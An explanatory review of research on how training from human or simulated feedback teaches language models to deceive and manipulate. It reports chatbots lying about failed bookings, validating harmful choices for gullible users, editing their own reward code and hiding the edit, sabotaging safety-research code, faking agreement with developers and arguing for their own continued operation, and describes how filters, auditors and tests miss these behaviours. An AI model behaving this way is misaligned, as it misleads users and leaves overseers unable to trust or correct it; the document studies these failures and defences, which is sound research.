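Williams and colleagues tried mixing examples of harmless behaviour into every round of training. The examples came from two public safety datasets and made up as much as 75% of the training examples. Harm fell slightly in some settings, but the method was not particularly effective in any of them. The added examples showed the chatbot how to behave well in general but did not change what a gameable user would reward, so the chatbot still gained by making an exception for that user.

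The safety data had a much clearer effect on standard safety tests. The researchers ran two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one test of toxic language. The first sycophancy test measures how much a user's hint changes the accuracy of the model's quiz answers. The second measures how much the model's feedback on a poem, argument or solution changes when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. The toxicity score is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

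| Chatbot | Sycophancy in quiz answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The booking chatbot, which had learned to invent reservations, got exactly the same scores as the original model. The therapy chatbot trained with safety data looked much safer than the original, though it still encouraged harmful behaviour.

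The tests missed these changes partly because they measure other things. A quiz does not show whether a chatbot will lie about a failed booking. The chatbot had also learned to misbehave only when it saw certain cues, such as notes about a gullible user, and the test questions contain no such notes. A commenter on the researchers' post suggested adding them to the tests. The researchers expected this to produce much worse scores and thought companies could afford to test their chatbots periodically against every user's stored notes, but warned that such tests would probably miss some of the harm.

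### Removing problematic conversations

The more promising remedy was a filter. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations chosen for training and removed those in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. This seems like an easier job than detecting manipulation in general, since any outsider can see that a therapist should not recommend heroin. The researchers tried several versions:

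- a plain instruction to look for harm
- a longer set of principles
- a five-point scale, which removed conversations that scored above 2
- a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do

No version was clearly the best, and combining the last two did not produce the sum of their benefits. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll reported that harm fell somewhat in the therapy setting, fell by a fairly small amount in the booking setting, and did not fall drastically in the other two.

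The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In the therapy and political settings, it recognised and removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned the behaviour from the conversations that remained. If a truck driver writes that cigarettes keep him awake on the road, for example, a reply that sympathises with his smoking might pass the filter and get a 6, while a reply that urges him to quit gets a 4. Neither reply is very harmful, but the chatbot learns from the difference that more validation earns a higher rating. It then extrapolates to replies more extreme than any it was trained on. In the therapy setting, the share of conversations the filter rejected rose to almost 100% during training.

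A company could use the same filter to block replies before users see them, and in these two settings it would catch most of the harm. But if it had to block nearly every reply, the chatbot would be useless. To prevent the problem in training, the company would need data in which users never consistently prefer the slightly more harmful of two acceptable replies. The researchers consider this much harder than removing the harmful replies.

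In the booking and advice settings, the filter did not detect the behaviour. Before filtering, the booking chatbot mostly lied. Afterwards it stopped claiming false successes and began talking users out of booking. One user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival but had said they worried the subtitles might be tiring. After the tool failed, the chatbot agreed that they could be and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first, without mentioning the error.

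A small example with invented ratings shows how filtering produces this result.

| Reply after the booking tool fails | User's rating | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the error | 3 | Keeps it |
| Claims that the booking succeeded | 8 | Removes it |
| Suggests that the user might not enjoy the event | 6 | Keeps it |

Training favours the false claim that a reservation was made unless the filter removes it. The best-rated remaining reply then steers the user away from the restaurant, and the honest reply is still rated lowest. Users will discover the lie if they turn up without a reservation, but they may never learn of the error if they have decided to stay at home.

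To help the filter as much as they could, the researchers showed it the tool's error message and explained in its instructions that the user could not see the message and that hiding an error was an example of deception. The filter still let through most of the replies that steered the user. Each of these replies looks like ordinary advice on its own, and whether it is manipulative depends on why the chatbot gives it. The difficulty of defining manipulation therefore remains even when all the relevant facts are available.

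Carroll compares this process to whack-a-mole. As long as users' ratings reward manipulation, removing one form leaves the incentive for others, which may be harder to see. The tampering detector in REALab failed in a similar way, although REALab trained the agent against a penalty instead of only removing conversations from the data.

After the talk, someone asked whether a model could identify gameable users so that their ratings could be left out of training. Carroll thought this might work, since the chatbot seemed able to detect which traits mattered. In the therapy setting, leaving out those ratings would remove the incentive to manipulate if nearly all gameable users were identified. It would not help with bookings, because no user can see the error message.

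### What simulated users can show

The simulated users rewarded bad behaviour because the researchers had instructed them to. In one version of the therapy setting, for example, a gameable user wanted the chatbot to affirm a decision to overspend. The experiments therefore do not show how many real people would reward such replies. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that some features of the settings are unrealistic. Real booking tools usually work, and risky decisions do not reliably turn out well.

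The experiments show what training does once the incentive exists, and this conclusion depends less on how realistic the experiments are. It requires only that some users sometimes reward replies that are bad for them, and that something in the conversation identifies these users. Both conditions seem likely. People enjoy agreement, rate replies before the consequences arrive, and cannot see everything a chatbot does on their behalf. The size and consistency of the effect are less certain, because real gameable users would be less uniform than simulated ones and their ratings would be noisier.

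The conversations were short, with one or two replies from the chatbot. The researchers tried training over as many as ten turns, but the training was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm. The results therefore provide little evidence about slow manipulation over weeks, but they show that training without long-term planning can produce serious manipulation.

Paid raters are harder to exploit than users in one respect. A chatbot usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

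### Evidence from human evaluators

Such general tricks work on people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to evaluate a model's answers to questions and the programs it wrote. RLHF made the model better at convincing evaluators that wrong answers were right.

To find out whether the flawed reward was responsible, the researchers trained the model again with a perfect one, which rewarded answers only if they were correct and programs only if they passed every test. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the questions, the new reward gave the model no incentive to write good explanations, and unconvinced evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. This training removed the reward for persuasion, but it produced correct answers that people could not recognise as correct. It also required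 an answer key, which does not exist for most of the advice people seek from chatbots.

A related problem reached the public seven months later, when OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company responded by changing the model's instructions on 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

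OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. In some cases the model's memory of a user also made the sycophancy worse, though the company had no evidence that this happened broadly. This was an early assessment, not a controlled experiment, so it does not show how much the clicks contributed.

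Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good before the release, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve it tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to a small trial in which users seemed to like the new version. That trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that had helped to make the model sycophantic. Such a check cannot detect a model that has become better at pleasing its raters. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

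In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with lies that users later discover, such as a false claim that a booking was made. But it would also reward a chatbot for making its users dependent or easier to please over several months, which training only on short-term feedback does not.

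### Crediting what evaluators thought they saw

Evaluators who see only part of what happened may still give ratings that contain accurate information about what they want. In the 2017 robot experiment, the people who approved mistakenly believed that the hand had grasped the ball, but their approval correctly indicated that grasping it was the goal. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating each rating as a judgement of the behaviour that the evaluator believed had occurred.

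They assume that people value certain features of an outcome and add them up. If $v_\omega$ is the value of feature $\omega$, then

$$\text{rating}=\sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega v_\omega \qquad\qquad \text{actual worth}=\sum_\omega \lambda_\omega v_\omega$$

where $\epsilon_\omega$ is how strongly the evaluator believes the feature to be present and $\lambda_\omega$ is how strongly it really is. Trainers who know the ratings and the beliefs can solve the first equation for the values, then use the second to work out what the behaviour was worth.

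Suppose a chatbot fails to book a table. The user rates it 2 if it admits this in a friendly way, and 8 if it claims in an equally friendly way to have succeeded. The user's beliefs in the two cases differ only in whether there is a table, so the table must be worth 6 points and the friendliness 2. The false claim came with friendliness but no table, so its inferred value is 2, and training on that value would give the lie no advantage over the honest reply.

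It would give the lie no disadvantage either. The user presumably dislikes being lied to, but the trainers can't tell how much from either rating, because the user didn't believe the chatbot was lying in either case. The trainers could find out by describing a friendly chatbot that lied about a booking and asking the user to rate it. If the user gives it −1, being lied to must be worth −3, and the false claim's recovered worth falls from 2 to −1. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs, taken across everything they observe, linearly span all the combinations of features that can actually occur.

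This method would remove the incentive to deceive evaluators about what happened, even when nobody detects the deception. But it is hard to know what evaluators believe. Lang and Forré consider it unrealistic to specify those beliefs exactly, or even to list the features that people care about. They show that a broader model is enough if it can represent every set of values and ratings compatible with the true one, and they tentatively suggest building it from the internal representations of large AI models. Their paper is theoretical and does not test this. The model of beliefs would also have to stay accurate for new replies that the chatbot produces during training. If it did not capture that a vague "all taken care of" leads users to expect a table, training would reward such vague replies.

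Modelling users' beliefs also helps less in the therapy setting than in the booking setting. If trainers know that a user wrongly believes smoking is harmless, they could correct for that belief. But a user who simply wants approval for a bad decision has seen and understood the whole reply, so modelling their beliefs would give the reply the same value as its rating.

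## Preference data written by the model being trained

Evaluators can strengthen a habit they dislike even if nobody has misled them. In RLHF, the model being trained usually writes the answers that people compare, so its habits determine which comparisons people can make. Each comparison records which answer is better but not why. If a chatbot mentions a certain brand in its good answers but not in its bad ones, people who choose the good answers will also reward the mentions of the brand.

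*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that training can turn an occasional habit of this kind into a constant one. The title is slightly misleading, because the evaluators judge honestly and nobody alters their recorded judgements. The model affects the feedback only by supplying the answers they judge.

### What a comparison leaves out

Suppose a chatbot gives advice about running, and an evaluator compares two of its answers at a time. The evaluator wants good advice and finds mentions of a shoe brand mildly annoying.

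| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Evidence about the brand |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice, mentions the brand | Bad advice, no brand | Seems to favour it |
| Good advice, mentions the brand | Bad advice, mentions the brand | None |
| Passable advice, no brand | Bad advice, no brand | None |
| Good advice, no brand | Good advice, mentions the brand | Counts against it |

Only the last comparison shows the evaluator's annoyance, and it can occur only if the chatbot sometimes gives good advice without the brand. The first comparison fits a preference for good advice and a preference for the brand equally well, so a reward model trained on many such pairs will probably learn some of each. Collecting more pairs from the same chatbot will not help. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Tie Learning* that a model can keep relying on an irrelevant feature even with unlimited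 data if the feature and the preference occur together in that data.

### An experiment with the word "AI"

Hahm and colleagues created such a link deliberately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to give two kinds of answer when a prompt contained the phrase "can you". One kind was accurate and safe but kept mentioning AI, whatever the subject. The other told the user to do harmful things and did not mention AI. The trained model used the word "AI" in 42.4% of its answers to prompts with the phrase and 11.8% of its answers to others.

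The model then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1, standing in for a human evaluator, ranked them by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst. When two answers differed in little except the word "AI", GPT-4.1 ranked the one without it higher 79.4% of the time. To check that people would judge the model's answers similarly, the researchers had 20 crowdworkers choose the best and worst answers to 1,000 prompts.

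| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Pairs judged by GPT-4.1 | Pairs judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions AI | Does not | 41.21% | 36.05% |
| Mentions AI | Mentions AI | 3.12% | 4.23% |
| Does not | Does not | 55.55% | 58.41% |
| Does not | Mentions AI | 0.12% | 1.31% |

When only one answer in a pair contained the word, GPT-4.1 preferred that answer 99.7% of the time. Keeping only the best and worst of four answers made the data more one-sided. About a fifth of all the answers contained the word, compared with 44% of the preferred answers and 3% of the rejected ones.

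The reward model trained on these pairs learned the opposite of its teacher's preference. In 76.9% of new pairs with similar content, it gave the higher score to the answer that mentioned AI.

The researchers then trained the original model in two ways. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, used the reward model's scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. Both methods raised the share of answers containing the word from 0.194 to 1.00. A third method, best-of-N sampling, leaves the model unchanged and returns the highest-scoring of several answers. With 16 answers, it raised the share from 0.20 to 0.60.

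The answers also became much better, because the model gave fewer harmful ones. A developer who measured only quality would have thought the training had succeeded.

A stray word does little harm, but the same process also amplified nine other biases with best-of-N sampling. Three were propaganda for sexism, populism and militarism, and three promoted Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike. In the other three, the model argued for its own continued operation, asked for more information and resources, or tried to improve its own reasoning.

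### How a small advantage grows

The size of the effect depends on how strongly training pursues the reward. For the RLHF objective with a drift price of $\beta$, the ideal solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so training multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If every biased answer scores $\Delta$ points more than every unbiased one, then

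$$\text{new odds of bias}=\text{old odds}\times e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

For example, suppose that 20% of a model's answers are biased and that these score one point more than the others.

| Price of drift, $\beta$ | Biased answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 97% |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result, which does not require all biased answers to have the same advantage. If a share $p$ of the original answers to a prompt has some trait, training changes that share by

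$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among answers with the trait, $m_0$ is the average among answers without it, and $Z$ is the average among all answers. The trait becomes more common whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$, whatever the reason for the difference. When $\beta$ is low, these averages depend mostly on the very best-scoring answers. A trait can therefore spread because of a few outstanding answers, even if answers with the trait score worse on average.

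Hahm and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 in their PPO training, so the training barely penalized drift from the original model. The rise to 100% is good evidence of the direction of the effect, but a higher $\beta$ might have produced a smaller rise.

### When bias and quality are unrelated

Hahm and colleagues trained two more versions of the model to test whether the link between bias and quality was responsible. In one version, answers that mentioned AI were only slightly better than answers that didn't, and in the other they were about equally good.

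| Link between the word and quality | Only the preferred answer has the word | Only the rejected answer has the word | Share of answers with the word, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 22.56% | 0.66% | Rises from 11.0% to 33.2% |
| Negligible | 5.74% | 9.21% | Does not rise |

Without the link, GPT-4.1's mild preference against the word appeared in the comparisons, and the amplification stopped. The weak version is more worrying because even a slight difference in quality tripled the share of biased answers.

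The phrase "can you" was unnecessary. When the researchers trained a model to link the word with quality on every prompt, choosing the best of 16 answers raised the share from 45.4% to 97.2%.

### Why an unbiased reward model does not prevent it

Using a reward model trained on somebody else's data does not necessarily avoid the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four leading reward models, all of which scored answers without the word higher when the content was similar. Best-of-N sampling with these models still amplified the bias. In the matched pairs, one of them, Skywork-Reward, scored answers with the word 4.5 points lower on average. But among the tampering model's own answers, it scored those with the word 31 points higher, because most of the answers without it were very bad.

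These reward models selected correctly from the available answers. Best-of-N sampling can't return a good answer that omits the word unless the model has written one. Reinforcement learning with the same reward models might eventually produce such answers, but the researchers did not test this.

A biased reward model can also increase use of the word in a model that never had the link. The researchers trained two ordinary models with reward models built from the tampered comparisons. Use of the word rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. These increases are much smaller than the rise to 100%, which suggests that the link within the original model caused much of that rise.

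A small amount of tampered data may be enough to amplify the bias. When the researchers mixed misleading pairs into an ordinary preference dataset, a 5% share amplified the bias about as much as the original tampered dataset did. They tested this only with best-of-N sampling, so it is unclear whether 5% would have the same effect in training.

### Repeating RLHF

Developers often repeat RLHF, collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers and using them to retrain the reward model. Hahm and colleagues did this for five rounds. In each new round, they added comparisons of answers from the previous round's best model, retrained the reward model on all the data, and used it to train the original model again.

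The bias rose about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, and more slowly in the fourth. The fifth round largely suppressed it, but quality also improved more slowly in that round.

| Pairs in the dataset | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred answer mentions AI | 41.21% | 16.88% |
| Both mention AI | 3.12% | 64.52% |
| Neither mentions AI | 55.55% | 18.56% |
| Only the rejected answer mentions AI | 0.12% | 0.04% |

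The new data diluted the misleading pairs without contradicting them. The dataset grew from 5,120 to 15,360 pairs, so these percentages imply that misleading pairs rose from about 2,100 to 2,600. Pairs that counted against the word stayed at about six. By the later rounds, almost every new answer contained the word, and comparing two such answers can teach the reward model about quality but not about the word.

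Restarting from the original model matters here. Developers who want to keep improving a model would naturally continue from the latest version instead, but each round would then start with a model that almost always shows the bias. Evaluators comparing its answers would rarely see an unbiased one they could prefer.

### More robust reward models

The researchers also tried three designs that are supposed to stop reward models from learning irrelevant features:

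- InfoRM discards information that does not help to predict people's preferences.
- WARM averages the parameters of several reward models.
- RRM adds pairs in which a good answer to a different prompt loses to a poor answer to the right one, so that general features of good answers no longer guarantee a win.

Quality in the next table is the model's win rate against its original version, where 0.5 would mean no improvement.

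| Reward model | Highest share of biased answers under PPO | Quality reached |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 1.00 | Above 0.9 |
| RRM | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| InfoRM | 0.59 | 0.64 |

The designs that limited the bias also prevented most of the improvement in quality. With best-of-N sampling, bias and quality rose together under all three designs.

These failures are understandable because the word did help predict which answer people preferred in this data. InfoRM would therefore not be expected to discard it, and WARM could not remove the bias by averaging models that had all learned it. In matched pairs, InfoRM scored the answer with the word higher 87.0% of the time and WARM 96.8%, so both were more biased than the ordinary reward model. RRM was less biased, at 62.6%.

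### Looking for two kinds of answer

If a model gives good biased answers and bad unbiased ones, its answers to a single prompt should fall into two groups. Hahm and colleagues built a detector based on this idea. It collects 512 answers to a prompt and tests whether the high-scoring and low-scoring ones form separate clusters in a language model's internal representations.

The detector flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the tampering model and two for an ordinary model. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", so the method could help investigators find what triggers a bias.

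The detector is much less reliable for individual prompts. Its reported false positive rate of 56% appears to mean that 56% of the flagged prompts did not contain the phrase, since its reported precision is 0.44. On that reading, 28 of the 50 flags were false alarms. The detector also missed 44% of the prompts that did contain the phrase. Some of the false alarms may have been partly right, because the model sometimes gave both kinds of answer to prompts without the phrase. Others probably arose because unbiased answers also vary in quality. A bias with a weaker link to quality might not produce separate clusters.

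### Comparisons that separate bias from quality

The comparisons need to include good answers without the bias. According to the *Alignment Tampering* project page, changing the reward model alone is not enough, and developers probably have to separate quality from bias when they generate answers, label them or optimise the model.

Moya and colleagues study adding ties as one way to do this. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in the irrelevant feature, with the winner chosen at random. A model that favours the feature will be wrong on about half of these pairs, so training pushes it towards indifference. Training on a tie has no effect if the model already treats the two answers equally, so the researchers choose the ties on which the model's preference is strongest.

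In one experiment, a small language model learned from pairs in which the safer answer was always preferred but also usually contained more emojis. In the test pairs, the safer answer usually contained fewer. The model identified the safer answer 68.4% of the time when 500 selected ties were added to its training, compared with 59.3% when 500 random ties were added. On a similar task with hotel recommendations, the figures were 92.1% and 74.6%.

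This approach removes the reward for a bias without requiring evaluators to notice it in ordinary answers. But someone has to know what the bias is and produce a version of the answer that differs in nothing else. Deleting emojis is easy, but removing the populism from a political essay without changing its quality would be much harder. Moya and colleagues leave the construction of reliable ties to future work.

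### Whether correcting one bias creates another

Once developers have identified a bias, they can also penalise it directly. For example, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreeing with users that stops RLHF from making a model more sycophantic. A penalty like this controls one trait, and training can still favour any other trait that correlates with high scores.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this with answer length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with an ordinary reward model and subtracted points for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model wrote. Each column below shows the average of four training runs.

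| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Model's stated confidence in its quiz answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended quiz questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned when a user objects | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and got more open-ended questions wrong. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy roughly unchanged, so the penalty caused both changes. The change in sycophancy, measured in the last row, was not statistically significant.

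Lamparth and colleagues explain this as pressure moving from one bias to another. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so leaving out expressions of doubt saves tokens without losing much reward. This is plausible, but the rise in confidence was small and the experiment did not isolate its effect on the reward. The fall in accuracy is the larger result, though it varied widely between runs.

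They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it or went too far, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the set. This is because the corrected reward will lead the model to write different answers, and the correction's effect depends on those answers. In their proof, the same reward model passes the same tests but produces different results with four starting models.

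Published corrections show a similar gap. One method for removing length bias cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across a set of test answers. But when Lamparth and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, which is how best-of-N sampling uses a reward model, all four leading reward models they tested favoured shorter answers after the correction. In three of them, this new bias was stronger than the original. None of the 30 published works in their survey reported enough evidence to show it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere.

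Developers can get better evidence by optimising a model against the corrected reward and then measuring what changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using two different starting models and checking true quality and at least length, confidence and sycophancy. These tests can rule out a shift only to the biases that developers measured. The experiments on alignment tampering measured the chosen bias and overall quality, so they do not show whether other biases grew when InfoRM or repeated RLHF limited use of the word "AI".

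### How the habit reinforces itself

Demski's self-reinforcing hypotheses gain influence by causing the feedback that confirms them, and a bias linked to quality grows in a similar way. It affects which answers evaluators see, they reward it through their choices, and the trained model then shows it more often. The evaluators do not change, unlike users who come to depend on an assistant. The bias stops growing once every answer contains it, because new comparisons then no longer favour it, but they can't count against it either.

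This can happen without the model wanting to spread the word "AI" or knowing that anyone is training it. In principle, a model that did want to preserve some trait could use the same weakness by doing its best work only in answers that displayed the trait. Someone who could manipulate a model's early training data could also create this link between the trait and the quality of its answers. Hahm and colleagues raise the possibility of data manipulation but did not test either scenario.

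They also leave open whether ordinary training produces harmful links of this kind. They offer only indirect evidence that it might, such as a finding that reward models trained to favour truthful statements also showed political bias.

Something close to this happened, harmlessly, during ordinary development. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced much of the problem to a reward for the playful style of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

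In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward for playfulness gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. The habit of using these words then spread to answers written without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI found many examples of it in the data used to train GPT-5.5, and believes that reusing models' own outputs for training helped reinforce it.

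Unlike in the experiment with the word "AI", the reward itself scored mentions of the creatures higher, probably because they made answers sound playful. The case still shows that an incidental habit can earn reward and enter later training data without anyone intending it. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. When employees tested the new model for coding, it still mentioned goblins often, so OpenAI added an instruction to mention them less.

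## Whether training against small manipulations prevents larger ones

OpenAI could stop rewarding goblins once it noticed them, but developers can correct only the habits they notice. Many of these are minor, such as flattery or padded answers. Developers would like each correction to carry over, so that a model trained not to flatter people also doesn't tamper with its reward code. This could happen if the model learned a general rule, such as not to exploit its evaluators, but it might learn only that flattery is no longer rewarded.

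Wang and colleagues rank exploits from superficial ones, such as padding, to tampering with tests and logs. They argue that rewarding minor shortcuts can teach a model to treat its evaluator as something to outwit. If they are right, leaving small manipulations uncorrected is dangerous, but correcting them won't necessarily prevent large ones.

### From flattery to editing the reward code

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a sequence of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious manipulation. The model first earned reward by agreeing with users' politics, then by rating poor work too highly, and later by altering a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked complete. Finally, the researchers gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, which it had never encountered in training.

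The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of these, it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A model that had not been trained on the earlier tasks never edited its reward in 100,000 trials.

Denison and colleagues then retrained the model to stop the early behaviours in the sequence. Reward tampering became rarer but did not disappear. Adding harmlessness training to the tasks did not prevent tampering either. Because the researchers designed each task to lead towards the next, the experiment establishes that manipulation can spread this way, but not how often it does in ordinary training.

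### How far a defence carries over

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a defence against one exploit works against others. It studied sycophancy (here, giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), padding, and code gaming, in which a model writes the expected results into its code or changes the tests.

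They first trained one model to exploit a reward model while a second system, the auditor, learned to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. Then they trained a new model with the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}}=R\cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where $A$ is the auditor's estimate, between 0 and 1, that an answer is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets how sharply doubt cuts the reward. The auditor gave genuine answers 0.89 on average and exploits 0.21. With $\gamma=2$, a typical genuine answer therefore keeps 79% of its reward and a typical exploit keeps 4%.

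| Exploit used to train the defence | Sycophancy | Answer length in tokens | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Padding | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

The defence trained on code gaming reduced code gaming by 41.7 points, while the one trained on sycophancy reduced it by 13.1, less than a third as much. Protection carried over better from code gaming to sycophancy, where the defence trained on code gaming achieved about half the reduction of the one trained on sycophancy.

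Sycophancy and padding produce similar activations in the reward model, so an auditor trained on one detects the other fairly well. Code gaming produces different activations, and an auditor trained on it and tested on another type of exploit, or the reverse, ranked a genuine answer above an exploit only 55% to 62% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%.

Training a model on one kind of exploit can also increase others. Training a model to exploit only coding tasks raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it only on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Developers therefore have good reason to correct sycophancy, though they will need a separate defence for their test code.

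How readily exploits spread depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. After training on some of the exploits, GPT-OSS models used the others more often whether or not they were asked to hack, while Qwen models did so only when asked. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), hacking that models learned during fine-tuning increased during reinforcement learning and spread to unfamiliar kinds of task, even in weak models.

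### When exploits lead to other misconduct

Learning to cheat can also lead a model to misbehave where doing so earns no reward. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in its prompt or through documents in its training data. Then they trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that allowed this cheating.

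The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, fake agreement with its developers' aims and reason about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of misconduct produces misconduct in unrelated situations.

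After ordinary safety training with chat-like requests, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but continued to misbehave in agentic tasks, which require it to act through tools. More varied safety training was effective, and preventing the model from cheating in the first place also worked.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that later training can hide misconduct in this way even in simple experiments. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to a set of general questions. But when they changed a question about being bored on a road trip to being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful, although the question had nothing to do with cooking.

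In another experiment, researchers trained models on insecure computer code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled code. A developer who checked only ordinary conversation would have concluded that the later training had worked.

Since later repair is unreliable, noticing the problem early would help. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracks a signal, measured only on coding exploits, that began to rise about 45 training steps before misconduct outside coding. The signal accounted for 77% of the variation in that misconduct between saved versions of the model. A developer who monitored it might have time to stop training, though the result does not establish that the signal would give warning of manipulation of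 human raters.

### Permission instead of punishment

MacDiarmid and colleagues found another effective remedy, inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%.

The likely explanation is that permission changes what the model learns from a rewarded exploit. Suppose a model has two broad patterns of behaviour, one that respects its developers' wishes and one that disregards them whenever doing so is rewarded, and the second starts with 5% of the weight. If the developers clearly don't want cheating, the first pattern might lead to cheating 2% of the time and the second 80%. A rewarded exploit then favours the second pattern by a factor of 40 and, if learning follows Bayes' rule, raises its weight from 5% to 68%. If the developers permit cheating,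 both patterns may lead to cheating 80% of the time, and a rewarded exploit leaves the weights unchanged.

Under a penalty, each undetected exploit would still favour the disrespectful pattern by a factor of 40. Permission works even for exploits that nobody notices. The example explains how one sentence in a prompt could have such a large effect while the reward stays the same, although real networks do not contain two separate characters.

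Inoculation prompting leaves the incentive to manipulate feedback intact, because a model trained this way on a faulty test still learns to exploit the test. The method reduces the chance that the model will generalize from this exploit to sabotage or deception, but it requires developers to anticipate the kind of exploit they are permitting.

Replications have produced mixed results. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in other situations, such as one where they could frame a colleague for breaking the law. Inoculation prompting reduced their misalignment to about the level of models that had never learned to cheat.

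Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate the model in advance, which would help if somebody else trained it later. They added about 56,000 invented documents to its training that presented cheating as a way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model came to describe cheating favourably, even when challenged, and approved of its own exploits. But when it later learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. It scored between 0.37 and 0.55 across runs on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

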